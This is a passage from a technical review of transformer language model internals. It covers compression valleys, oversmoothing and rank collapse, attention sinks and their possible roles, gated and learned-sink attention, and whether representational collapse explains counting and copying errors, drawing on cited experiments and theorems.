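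In the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested, α*R* stayed small compared with *M* throughout the valley, so the low entropy came from the length of one token's vector and not from alignment among the others. They confirmed this in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first feed-forward layer adds to the opening marker. The marker's vector no longer grew, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations arise at more than one layer, and the valley disappeared only when they intervened at all of those layers.

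They used these results to develop an account of how language models process text, called Mix-Compress-Refine. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, attention is spread widely and tokens exchange information. Massive activations then appear, the entropy drops, and most heads attend to the sink, which limits further mixing. In about the last 15% of the layers, the other tokens grow until their lengths are closer to the marker's, and attention shifts to specific nearby positions.

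The account fits how performance changes with depth. Simple classifiers trained on a layer's representations worked best at 25% to 75% of the depth, inside the valley, while next-token prediction kept improving to the end. The classifiers' success would be hard to explain if the valley left tokens indistinguishable. The "compress" part of the account has less support, because the theorem explains the low entropy without requiring the model to discard information about the ordinary tokens.

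A model can also work without a valley. In *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors*, Su (2026) trained several models of about 450 million parameters. A standard transformer had a valley and gave the first token 26% of its attention on average. A version with learned gates on the attention output gave the first token less than 1%, had no clear valley, and predicted slightly better.

### What measurements of trained models have found

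Dovonon and colleagues published an early comparison in 2024 of models that are now old. Four image models trained on ImageNet moved towards collapse with depth, although the effective rank stayed fairly high in the models with only 12 layers. A small image model trained on CIFAR-100 moved away from collapse on all three measures. Crammed BERT, the only language model tested, alternated between more and less smoothing.

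Later measurements cover larger decoder-only models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that average cosine similarity in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models changes little between layers until the last one, where it drops, most clearly in Pythia. Steady oversmoothing would instead make similarity rise with depth.

*OrthoRank* (2025) found that in several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, tokens at positions 91 to 100 became more similar to the first token (the sink) from layer to layer, but their similarity to the token at position 50 had no consistent trend. A plot of similarity to the first token could therefore look like evidence of collapse even when the ordinary tokens are not converging. An average over all pairs is less affected by the sink, because in a sequence of *n* tokens only a fraction 2/*n* of the pairs include it. That fraction is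 0.2% for 1,000 tokens, but 20% for ten.

The most detailed measurements come from Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*. They studied Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral 7B on web text, encyclopaedia articles and code, and found a positive average cosine at every layer. They then separated the effect of a head's value weights from the effect of mixing values across tokens. In Llama 3 8B, giving each token only its own transformed value lowered the average cosine. Mixing those values with the model's actual attention weights raised it again, to slightly above its starting point, and mixing them with uniform weights raised it much further. Results were similar in the other models, though uniform attention made less difference in GPT2-XL.

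Their theory explains why the outcome varies between heads. Like the eigenvalue condition of Dovonon and colleagues, it depends on the value weights. More uniform attention makes tokens more similar if a head's value weights tend to map the difference between two tokens to a vector that points in broadly the same direction as that difference. About half of the heads met this condition, and few met the condition under which more uniform attention makes tokens less similar. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that value weights and skip connections could offset the mixing, but rarely do in trained models.

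This is good evidence that attention pushes tokens together in real models, but only slightly, because it concentrates on a few tokens. However, the calculations cover one attention step at a time. The researchers did not run the rest of the model with uniform attention or compare inputs on which the model succeeds with inputs on which it fails.

Greater similarity does not necessarily make a model worse. Among the six designs for which Su reports similarity, the standard transformer had the lowest average cosine similarity, 0.54, and the worst perplexity, 14.79 (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). The design with the highest average, 0.66, had the best perplexity, 14.09. This design, which feeds information from the input embeddings back into the attention at every layer, needed 885 principal components to capture 99% of the variation between tokens, compared with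 839 for the standard transformer. Its tokens were therefore more alike in direction but spread over more dimensions. The designs differ in too many ways to show that similarity helps. But Su blames oversmoothing for a severe loss of token identity in standard transformers, and these averages do not support that claim.

### A model that really did collapse

The original 2017 transformer applied normalisation after each skip connection. This arrangement, called Post-Norm, makes training less reliable than the placement most models use now. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, trained 48-layer Post-Norm models with about 180 million parameters on web text. The run with a peak learning rate of 0.0006 trained normally for all 40,000 steps. The run at 0.0008 collapsed around step 2,644, when the loss and the similarity of the final-layer tokens both rose sharply.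 Runs at three higher rates also collapsed.

Their measure of similarity, *t*, is the share of the total squared size of *X* that comes from the mean. It equals 1/(1 + *r*²), where *r* is the deviation ratio, so *t* is 1 when all tokens are identical. Before training, attention in these models is close to an even average over all earlier tokens. For long inputs, their formula implies that each attention step multiplies *t*/(1 − *t*) by 1 + *s*, where *s* is the strength of attention relative to the skip connection. Under the usual starting weights *s* is 1/9, so attention alone would raise *t* from 0.01 to about 0.6 over 48 layers. Subtracting the even average from the attention matrices removed most of the rise. The feed-forward layers, which used the SwiGLU activation, lowered the similarity slightly, whereas the ReLU layers in Giorlandino and Goldt's theory raise it.

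The collapse weakens the gradients that could separate the tokens again. As the tokens collapse, the vectors entering each normalisation step grow, and normalisation shrinks the gradient in proportion. In a Post-Norm model, the gradient along the skip connection also passes through this step, so it shrinks at layer after layer as it travels back. In the run that collapsed at step 2,644, the gradients in early layers fell by orders of magnitude within about ten steps. Wang, Han and colleagues do not know what triggers the collapse at a particular step.

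They also worked out what a collapsed model can predict. If its final token representations are all identical, it must give the same probabilities at every position. The lowest loss then comes from giving each token a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. For a model close to collapse, they prove that

$$\text{loss} \ge \text{frequency loss} - \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}\,\lVert W \rVert\,\varepsilon$$

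where ε is an upper limit on the size of the final layer's deviation from the mean and ‖*W*‖ is the most that the output matrix can stretch a vector. The collapsed runs behaved as predicted, with losses that stayed near the frequency loss. When the researchers trained on only a single batch or a single sequence, the loss approached the value for the token frequencies in that smaller sample.

A fully collapsed model is therefore very different from one that makes fluent, specific errors. Suppose a model outputs "Marie Curie was born in 1871", when the correct year is 1867. To do so, it must give high probability to "born" after "was" and to a year after "in". A collapsed model would rank the same common token, perhaps "the" or a comma, first in both places.

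Full collapse at an earlier layer would have the same result, because neither attention nor a feed-forward layer can separate token representations that are already identical. A model that produces fluent text therefore has not fully collapsed at any layer, including the most compressed layer of a compression valley.

A partial collapse is still possible. The model's representations of two names or two dates might be so similar that it confuses them, even while it keeps other tokens apart. Evidence for this has to come from measuring those tokens, because an average over the whole input could easily miss their similarity.

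### Controls to run

Measurements of collapse should exclude the sink in the first position, which can dominate the result. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the largest principal component in GPT-2 accounted for 96.7% of the variance between tokens with the first position included, and 3.9% without it. The exclusion has to happen after the model has run, because deleting the opening marker from the prompt only makes another token the first one. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that 99.65% of the tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary produce a massive activation in that position.

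Excluding the first position is not always enough. In Llama 3.1 8B, run without its usual opening marker, excluding it lowered the largest component's share only from 98% to 91%. Massive activations can also occur at full stops and line breaks, which might explain why the share stayed high. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) therefore identifies the sink as the position with the largest activations instead of assuming that it comes first. One can also rescale every token to length 1 before computing the effective rank, which raises the result for the perpendicular tokens of lengths 10, 1 and 1 from 1.76 back to 3.

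**Centring the vectors** helps because subtracting the average token removes any large component that all tokens share. For the three tokens with a shared vector of length 10, centring raises the effective rank from 1.50 to 2, the maximum for three centred tokens. Centring does not remove the effect of a massive activation. Principal component analysis routinely centres the data, but the largest component in GPT-2 still dominated until the first position was removed.

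Subtracting the input's own average from its token vectors also makes the average cosine useless. If the centred vectors have equal lengths, their average cosine is always −1/(*n* − 1), however they are arranged. For cosine similarity, it is better to subtract an average computed from a separate set of texts.

A drop in rank on a prompt that the model gets wrong may be the drop that any prompt would cause. In Pythia 410M, the compression valley begins at layer 5 whatever the input, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found much the same curves for code, prose and mathematics. Repeating the measurement on the same number of random tokens, with the same sink removal, shows how much of the drop is specific to the prompt.

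Measurements of collapse are most informative when they compare the same model's right and wrong answers to questions of similar length and type, at the same layer and the same point in the answer.

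## Interpreting attention sinks

Attention sinks can distort a measurement of collapse, but they are also relevant to whether collapse explains how models fail. Barbero and colleagues argue that language models learn to use sinks because sinks slow the mixing of tokens. If so, strong sinks are indirect evidence that trained models are at risk of collapse. But other researchers explain sinks without invoking collapse, and some recent models do well with little attention on the first token.

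### How a head uses a sink to do nothing

Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head cannot give every token zero weight, even when none is relevant to it. It can get much the same result by placing its weight on a token with a very small value vector. For example, one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. Barbero and colleagues found that, in this head, the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. The head therefore makes a large change to the token representation after an apostrophe. Elsewhere it adds almost nothing, and the skip connection carries the representation forward nearly unchanged. The researchers call this second mode an approximate no-op ("no operation").

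Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, write this behaviour as a gate. If a head places weight *a* on the sink, and the sink's value vector is zero, its output is

$$z = (1-a)\,\bar v$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of the other values, using the remaining weights rescaled to add up to 1. A sink weight of 0.95 shrinks the head's output to 5% of that average. Fu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector was close to zero in several model families. Setting it to exactly zero cost almost no performance, which suggests that these models use the first token mainly as a place to put spare attention.

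A sink with a large value vector would instead make the tokens that attend to it more alike, because each would receive nearly the same large vector.

### What the sink rate counts

The sink rate is the share of a model's heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold ε:

$$\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h}\mathbf{1}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha_{i1}^{(\ell,h)} > \varepsilon\Big)$$

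Here *L* is the number of layers, *H* the number of heads per layer, *T* the number of tokens, and $\alpha_{i1}$ the weight that token *i* places on the first token. The indicator **1** is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Barbero and colleagues normally set ε to 0.3, but used a stricter 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 family. On the first 64 tokens of 170 varied texts, 46% of heads passed this test in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model, and 78% in the 405-billion model. The 78% is a share of heads, and by itself it implies only that the marker receives at least 63% of the attention.

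Sink rates are comparable only at the same threshold and text length. A head that gives half its attention to the first token counts as a sink at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.8. Length matters because early tokens have few others to attend to. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token 7% of its attention on average in a text of 64 tokens, and 0.4% in one of 2,048.

### The case that sinks slow mixing

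The argument of Barbero and colleagues rests on a bound for how strongly one token's starting vector can affect another token's final representation. It extends their earlier work on over-squashing to several heads:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}, \qquad \bar\alpha^{(\ell)}_{ab} = \sum_h \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{ab} + \delta_{ab}$$

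The left side is how much token *j*'s representation after *L* layers changes per unit of a very small change in token *i*'s starting vector. The right side sums over every path from *i* to *j*. A path has one token per layer, $k_1$, $k_2$ and so on, and under a causal mask it can only stay in place or move to a later token. Each step contributes a factor $\bar\alpha$, the sum of all heads' attention weights for that step. If the path stays at the same token, $\delta_{ab}$ adds 1 for the skip connection. The constant *C* accounts for the most that any layer's weights can stretch a difference.

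A sink makes the sum over paths from one token to another smaller. Suppose a model with three layers and one head reads an opening marker followed by "Maria lost her". Six paths lead from "Maria" to "her". If every token spreads its attention evenly, the sum over these paths is 1.76. If every token after the marker instead gives the marker 0.9 of its attention and divides the rest evenly, the sum is 0.12. The causal mask prevents the marker from drawing on "Maria", so none of the paths runs through the marker, and any attention the marker receives is taken away from them.

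The bound shows how sinks could limit mixing, but it gives little information about how much mixing actually occurs. It treats the attention weights as fixed when the input changes, and it leaves out layer normalisation. The constant can also be very large. With *C* = 2 and 32 layers, it multiplies the sum by about 4 billion.

Low sensitivity isn't always desirable, either. If the model needs "Maria" to complete the sentence, a sum of 0.12 might mean that too little information gets through, which is called over-squashing. Limiting mixing is useful only if the heads still respond to the tokens that matter, as the apostrophe head does.

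Barbero and colleagues predict that larger models and models trained on longer texts need stronger sinks, because both have more mixing to control. The Llama 3.1 figures fit this. To test the effect of length, they trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying the length of the training sequences. Sinks were almost absent in the models trained on sequences of 128 tokens. They became more common as the sequences got longer, then levelled off. All the models reached similar validation losses.

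These trends would also be expected if sinks only switched off idle heads, so they are not specific to the protective account. The Llama models differ in width and number of heads as well as depth, and a model with more heads may have more specialised ones that are idle most of the time. Longer sequences also contain more irrelevant material for an idle head to avoid.

### Removing the first token

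The most direct test of mixing used Gemma 7B. Barbero and colleagues gave the model a paragraph about Shakespeare and changed one word from "greatest" to "best", which kept the number of tokens the same. They tracked how far the change spread to the other tokens' representations. When they left out the opening marker, the change spread much more, and attention became much smoother in the four heads they plotted.

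In a second test, the model had to add up longer and longer lists of numbers. Its final representations deviated more from their mean when the marker was present, and the difference grew with prompt length. This measure was the raw size of the deviation, so the marker's own vector could account for part of the difference unless the calculation excluded it.

The main objection is that deleting the marker also takes the model outside its training conditions. In the paper's own experiments, removing the marker from a model that always had it in first position during training cut the sink rate from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The typical probability of the correct next token therefore fell by a factor of about 130. If Gemma depends on its marker in a similar way, the changed word's effect might spread further because of a general breakdown, and the test cannot distinguish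 this from the loss of a specific protection against mixing.

The experiment also varied the rules for the marker and for attention between documents. A second model trained with the marker always in first position broke down in the same way without it. In every other configuration, the loss was between 2.67 and 2.70, while the sink rates ranged from 28% to 91%. So a model could have far fewer first-token sinks and predict about as well. However, models with 120 million parameters may be too shallow for excess mixing to do much harm.

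A less drastic intervention would leave the marker in place and weaken the attention to it. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports one that works in the smallest GPT-2 model, where each head adds a learned constant, the query bias, to every query. Setting this bias to zero greatly shrinks the sink. Repeating the Shakespeare test with such an intervention would be more informative, if the model still predicted text well. Researchers could also intervene on single heads, since *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the first token may matter to the whole model even when some sink heads are expendable.

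### Sinks as switches

Súkeník and colleagues partly support the protective account. Their measurements show that spreading a head's attention evenly usually makes tokens more alike, so concentrated attention does limit similarity. But a head can concentrate its attention without using a sink. Each token could attend only to itself, a pattern they call diagonal attention, and the head would then not mix tokens.

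Diagonal attention is less common than sinks. About 10% of the heads in Gemma 7B place at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal, compared with only 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. Súkeník and colleagues explain why sinks are more common by comparing what each pattern can do and what it requires.

Diagonal attention stops communication between tokens but still changes each token. A head that attends to a sink with a zero value vector changes nothing, and is called a hard switch. It can be proved that, under certain geometric conditions, a head can only be a hard switch by using a sink. Without one, the head would need values that cancel out or a zero value for the current token, and either would destroy information that later tokens may need to copy.

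Training usually penalises large weights, and a sink can need much smaller weights than diagonal attention, in which each token attends to itself. A sink needs a query-key matrix with only one large singular value because every token attends to the same place, whereas diagonal attention has to tell all the tokens apart. For 1,024 perpendicular tokens and equally sharp attention, the singular values add up to 32 units for the sink and 1,024 for the diagonal. Súkeník and colleagues prove that sinks have a similar advantage in a task where some tokens copy their predecessor and others stay idle. In single-block models that they trained on this task, the weight penalty for diagonal attention grew almost in proportion to length beyond 100 tokens, while the penalty for a sink hardly grew. The advantage depends on the task, however, and the penalty can be lower for diagonal attention when its update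 to each token is useful.

Ran-Milo (2026) proves a stronger result for a narrower task in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*. Each input contains an opening marker, one trigger token and ordinary tokens with random content. The network must output the average of all the tokens so far except the marker when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. In a single layer of softmax attention, as the worst error approaches zero, the attention weight on the marker must approach 1 at every non-trigger position, with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

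The proof is by contradiction. If an ordinary token placed substantial weight on some content, the value weights would have to shrink that content almost to nothing to keep the token's output close to zero. Because the content is random, this would have to happen for many vectors, including pairs that differ clearly. But the network's output at the trigger must be an average that depends on which vector of the pair was in the input, and after the shrinking both would produce nearly the same output.

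With several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. It also applies only to networks made of attention alone, so it does not show that a complete language model must have sinks. Ran-Milo then constructs an attention layer that uses ReLU instead of softmax, so its weights need not add up to 1. That layer solves the task exactly and places no weight on the marker.

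The single-layer theorem counts against reading every sink as evidence of a defence against rank collapse. A single layer cannot average its tokens repeatedly, yet it still needs a sink, because its attention weights must add up to a fixed total and the task sometimes requires no output.

### Why the first token becomes the sink

These results explain why a sink is useful, but not how one forms at the first token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the process to massive activations, the extreme values that also produce compression valleys. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's representation suddenly grows at layer 7, where the normalisation weights and the feed-forward layer both amplify it. Skip connections carry the large vector onwards, and strong sinks appear in the next layer. From then on, the vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the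 input, giving the attention heads a stable target.

In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask why the first token's representation grows. Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so attention never averages its value with others. Later tokens receive averages, which vary less. For example, the average of 100 independent numbers with the same spread has a tenth of that spread. In Llama 2 7B, a few unusually large neurons in an early feed-forward layer respond to the first token's greater variance and write huge values into a few dimensions of its representation.

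Li and colleagues tested this explanation by creating sinks at other positions. When they prevented the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, it became a sink. Amplifying its deviation from the average attention output had the same effect, but making the whole output vector larger did not. They reproduced the masking and amplification results in Llama 3 8B. In this account, a sink is a side effect of averaging within a layer and forms whether or not the tokens are close to collapse.

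An attention sink does not require a massive activation, though. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that multiplies its value vectors by learned gates. The average of the largest activations fell from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 30% of the attention. Massive activations may therefore be how most current models form sinks, but not the only way to form them.

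### Models that hardly use the first token

If a sink makes up for the fixed attention budget, loosening the budget should make it unnecessary. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned number *b* in the denominator of its softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{k \le i}\exp(s_{ik})}$$

The weights on real tokens can now add up to less than 1, and a head with a large *b* can attend to almost nothing. This learned sink has no value vector, so it adds nothing to the output. Fu and colleagues report that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which also has learned sinks.

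The benchmarks in the model card compare gpt-oss with other OpenAI models, so they do not isolate the effect of the learned sink. Fu and colleagues provide a controlled comparison by training models of three sizes from scratch. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the scores were:

| Parameters | Standard attention | Learned sink | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.5 | 40.3 | 40.4 |
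| 1 billion | 42.6 | 43.3 | 42.7 |
| 2 billion | 45.5 | 46.4 | 46.3 |

The gains are all below one point. They show that a model can work without a first-token sink, but not that removing the sink is a large improvement. The paper's long-context scores measure the effect of a separate change to the training loss, so they do not settle this question.

Gated attention multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token's representation, using either one number for the whole output or one for each entry. In a 15-billion-parameter model, Qiu and colleagues found that using one for each entry reduced the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, a larger improvement than they got by adding a similar or greater number of parameters as extra heads or feed-forward units.

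They also tested models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and other tasks on long inputs. After further training on sequences of 32,000 tokens, they stretched the models' position encoding with a method called YaRN to reach 128,000 tokens:

| Input length | Standard, before stretching | Gated, before stretching | Standard, after stretching | Gated, after stretching |
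|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 61.2 | 76.7 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

The two models perform almost equally within the trained context length, so sinks seem neither to help nor to hurt there. The models differ greatly only when the context is extended beyond that length. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that the standard model relies on its sinks to regulate attention, and that these sinks adapt poorly when the position encoding changes.

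Much of the improvement in perplexity has little to do with sinks. When Qiu and colleagues restricted the gates to values between 0.5 and 1, the first token still received 45% of the attention, but the model kept nearly half the gain. With gates shared between heads, the first token received 30% and the model kept about 85%. They attribute part of the benefit to the extra non-linear step that a gate adds between the value weights and the output projection.

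Developers have since used gated attention in much larger models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens. It uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers and a form of linear attention, which does not use softmax, in the other 69. Kimi K3's developers report benchmark scores but no measurements of its sinks. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of gating on sinks in their own experiments, but their models had only about one million parameters.

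### What this means for the protective account

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are "necessary for effective long-context learning". The results of Qiu and colleagues contradict this for sinks on the first token. A weaker version of the claim could still be true, because gated models can switch off a head. The average gate value in the 15-billion-parameter model was only 0.12, so the gates suppressed most of the attention output. Such a model may mix its tokens as little as one with strong sinks.

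Testing the weaker version would require a model whose heads cannot easily switch off. Li and colleagues came close by rescaling every head's output to a standard size before the output projection. A small value vector then no longer produces a small output, although the projection could still suppress some directions. In models with 152 million parameters, this weakened the sinks and lowered the average validation loss from 2.78 to 2.74 over four runs. Qiu and colleagues tried a similar normalisation in their 15-billion-parameter model, and perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.85. Neither result suggests that heads need to switch off to keep a model from collapsing. But weakening sinks does not always help, since the loss got worse when Li and colleagues weakened them by replacing softmax with a sigmoid function.

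Effective rank also rose in the models with rescaled heads, from an average of 344 to 446. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) found a similar change in a gated Qwen model with about one billion parameters, where the attention output had a higher effective rank after the gate than before it. If sinks were the main protection against collapse, one might expect effective rank to fall without them. But part of the rise in the rescaled models could come from shrinking the first token's outlier dimensions, with no change in how distinct the ordinary tokens are. The Qwen result compares two points within one model rather than models with and without sinks.

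### How to read a strong sink

In a standard softmax model, a strong sink is most likely normal. Most heads in Llama 3.1 405B have one on ordinary text, so finding one on a prompt that the model answers wrongly is not, by itself, evidence of what went wrong. The first thing to check is the length of the sink's value vector. If it is close to zero, the head is contributing little, but if it is large, the head is adding a similar vector to many tokens, which needs a different explanation.

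A sink could be a symptom if a head keeps attending to it when relevant content is present. For example, if an apostrophe appeared and the apostrophe head still attended to the marker, the model would lose whatever that head normally supplies. To show this, researchers would need to compare the same head on similar prompts that the model gets right and wrong, then move its attention to the relevant token and see whether the answer improves. Strengthening or weakening every sink at once tests this poorly. Shi and colleagues partly weakened the sinks in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and gained less than one point on each of five benchmarks. They conclude that sinks have a useful function and are not harmful in themselves.

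Showing that a sink protects against collapse would require weakening it in a model that still predicts text well and finding that the ordinary tokens become harder to tell apart. In a model with gates or learned sinks, heads can be inactive even when they give little attention to the first token, so the test also has to record the gate values or the weight on the learned sink.

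## Testing the explanation on repetition, copying and counting errors

The most direct theoretical support for the collapse explanation comes from repeated text. A model that represents a run of 500 ones and a run of 501 identically cannot count both correctly. The 2024 representational collapse theorem concerns such pairs. Unlike the rank-one theorem of Dong and colleagues, it applies to decoder-only models with skip connections, normalisation and feed-forward layers.

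### How close becomes identical

Barbero and colleagues compare a sequence of *n* tokens with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. Let $h_n$ and $h^*_{n+1}$ be the two final-token representations after the last layer. For any positive number ε, however small, there is a length beyond which

$$\lVert h_n - h^*_{n+1} \rVert_1 < \varepsilon$$

The left side adds up the absolute differences between entries. The theorem assumes that all representations stay bounded and that the effect of positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position, fades to zero with distance. It does not give the length at which the two representations become close.

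The proof follows one attention step. Both final tokens start as the same vector, so the skip connection contributes the same amount to each. The theorem needs a repeated token because a skip connection could keep two different tokens apart. The attention outputs can still differ, because the extra copy receives some weight and the shared tokens, which are one position further from the end, may receive different weights. In a long sequence, the softmax gives the extra copy almost no weight. Positional effects fade with distance, so only a limited number of tokens have noticeably different scores, and their share of the weight also shrinks towards zero. The two final tokens therefore enter the next layer almost equal, and the same argument applies there.

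Rounding can then erase a small difference. Suppose an opening marker precedes a run of *n* ones, the final token attends equally to every token, and one entry of the value vector is 0 for the marker and 1 for each digit. The attention output in that entry is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.90909 for 10 ones, 0.91667 for 11, 0.98039 for 50 and 0.98077 for 51. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose only values between 0.5 and 1 are multiples of 1/256. In this format the outputs for 10 and 11 stay distinct, but those for 50 and 51 both round to 0.98047. The output rounds to 1 for every count from 511 upwards.

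The result depends on how the model stores the count. Bfloat16 values are closer together near zero, so if the entry were 1 for the marker and 0 for each digit, neighbouring counts would stay distinct up to about 180. Two whole vectors also become identical only if every pair of matching entries rounds to the same value. If matching entries differed by 0.0001 and lay between 1 and 2, where bfloat16 values are 0.0078 apart, about 1.3% of the pairs would still round to different values. Two vectors of 3,000 entries would then differ in about 38 places.

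The example also shows that softmax makes counting hard because it turns totals into proportions. Barbero and colleagues prove that without a causal mask or positional encoding, a transformer represents "10" and "1100" identically, because half the digits in each are ones. A mask and positional encoding can make the representations differ, but the model then has to learn that the order of the digits doesn't affect the count.

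Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, prove that rounding can also erase information about a sequence's length while the softmax adds up its terms. In bfloat16, a running total of ones stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. Once the totals in every layer have stalled, further repeats leave the model's next-token scores exactly the same. The proof covers models without positional encoding and some that subtract a penalty for distance, but not those with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which most current language models use. In 16-bit arithmetic, it guarantees only that each layer's total stalls within 2¹⁶ additions, which for 32 layers could take up to about 2.1 million tokens. Totals can stall much sooner, as in the bfloat16 example, but a total of ones in 32-bit arithmetic would not stall until about 16.8 million.

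### The 2024 experiments

Barbero and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 on strings of digits. When they asked for the last digit of a string of ones followed by a zero, the model began to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit, and when ones and zeros alternated. A hint that the digit was not necessarily a one restored much of the accuracy.

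The researchers also asked the model to add up ones, count the ones in a string, and count how often a word appeared in a sentence. Errors grew quickly with length, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step working. The most common answer by far was 100, which suggested to them that the model was making a rough estimate instead of counting.

The researchers compared representations in Gemma 7B, a smaller open model, for prompts that differed by a single extra 1. When the prompts were runs of 1s, the difference between their last-layer representations was near the limit of machine precision at about 50 digits. With random digits, the representations converged more slowly. In a copying prompt, a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart.

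These experiments only partly pass the four checks. The setting matches the theorem in most respects, but the assumption about positional encoding is doubtful. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that its effect does not always fade with distance. The theorem does not cover the last-digit test, because a zero after a run of ones is not a repeated token. Barbero and colleagues attribute errors on that test to over-squashing, since a late token has few paths to the final representation. The counting prompts given to Gemini had instructions about the answer format after the digits, so their final token was not a repeated digit either.

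The copying errors came from Gemini, while the measurements of merging representations came from Gemma. For counting, Gemma provided both errors and measurements, and it miscounted more often than Gemini. But the researchers did not test whether Gemma's errors began at the length where its representations merged. Input length alone might have predicted the errors just as well as merging.

The interventions offer some support for the explanation, but the evidence is incomplete. Commas kept Gemma's representations apart and alternating digits improved Gemini's accuracy, but nobody measured both effects for either intervention. The hint is more informative because it left the digits unchanged. If it came after the digits, the causal mask prevented it from changing their representations, so the model must still have had the zero available and failed to use it without the hint. If the hint came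 first, it could have changed how the model processed the digits.

### Was the information lost?

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts almost surely have different final-token representations in a decoder-only model. This does not rule out representational collapse altogether, because different representations can still be very close. The proof uses the fact that the distance between two prompts' representations is a very smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They construct weights that separate the two prompts, which rules out the first case. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of being in the set where the distance is zero, and training by gradient descent does not move them into it.

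Both theorems can be true, because a distance can shrink towards zero without ever reaching it. In the example with the marker, the gap between neighbouring counts is 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), which is positive for every *n*. The injectivity proof treats weights and representations as exact real numbers, and Nikolaou and colleagues say that quantisation, which rounds numbers to a coarser scale, can create collisions.

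Their two tests found no collisions, but neither compared two long runs that differed by one repeat, which is the hardest case. The first compared 100,000 prompts drawn from ordinary text and code, about 5 billion pairs. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. The second took the ten prompts with the closest representations and tried every possible next token after each. Most of these comparisons were between different final tokens, which a skip connection helps to separate.

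von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested lower precision in Llama 3 and Qwen models. No collisions appeared when he rounded the models' internal activations to 8 bits, and a small number appeared at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. He also found that the hardest pairs to separate moved closer together as prompts grew longer, relative to the number of tokens that differed. Part of this trend could come from the division, since longer prompts can differ in more places.

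Even when representations are distinct, the details of the input can be hard to recover from them. *Rep2Text* (2025) trained decoders to reconstruct a passage from the final token's representation at layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B. A score for overlap in wording fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token ones, though the reconstructions kept the general topic much better. An injectivity theorem therefore does not show that later layers can use every detail of the prompt.

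In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) checked directly whether count information was missing from models' representations. They gave models delimited lists of identical items, such as "a,a,a", and found the length up to which each model usually gave the exact count. In six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, they fitted a linear readout to recover the count from the last token's representation. Within a model's limit, the rounded readout from early layers was right 69% to 96% of the time. Beyond the limit, the early readout still rose with the true count, but more slowly. The last layer's readout fell as the true count rose.

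The researchers could not read an exact count beyond the limit from any layer they probed, so the models seem to have lost some information early and failed to use some of what remained. The loss of precision fits representational collapse, but the reversal does not, because merging representations would make the readout level off. However, the researchers fitted the readout on shorter lists, so it could have missed a count that the models stored differently on longer ones.

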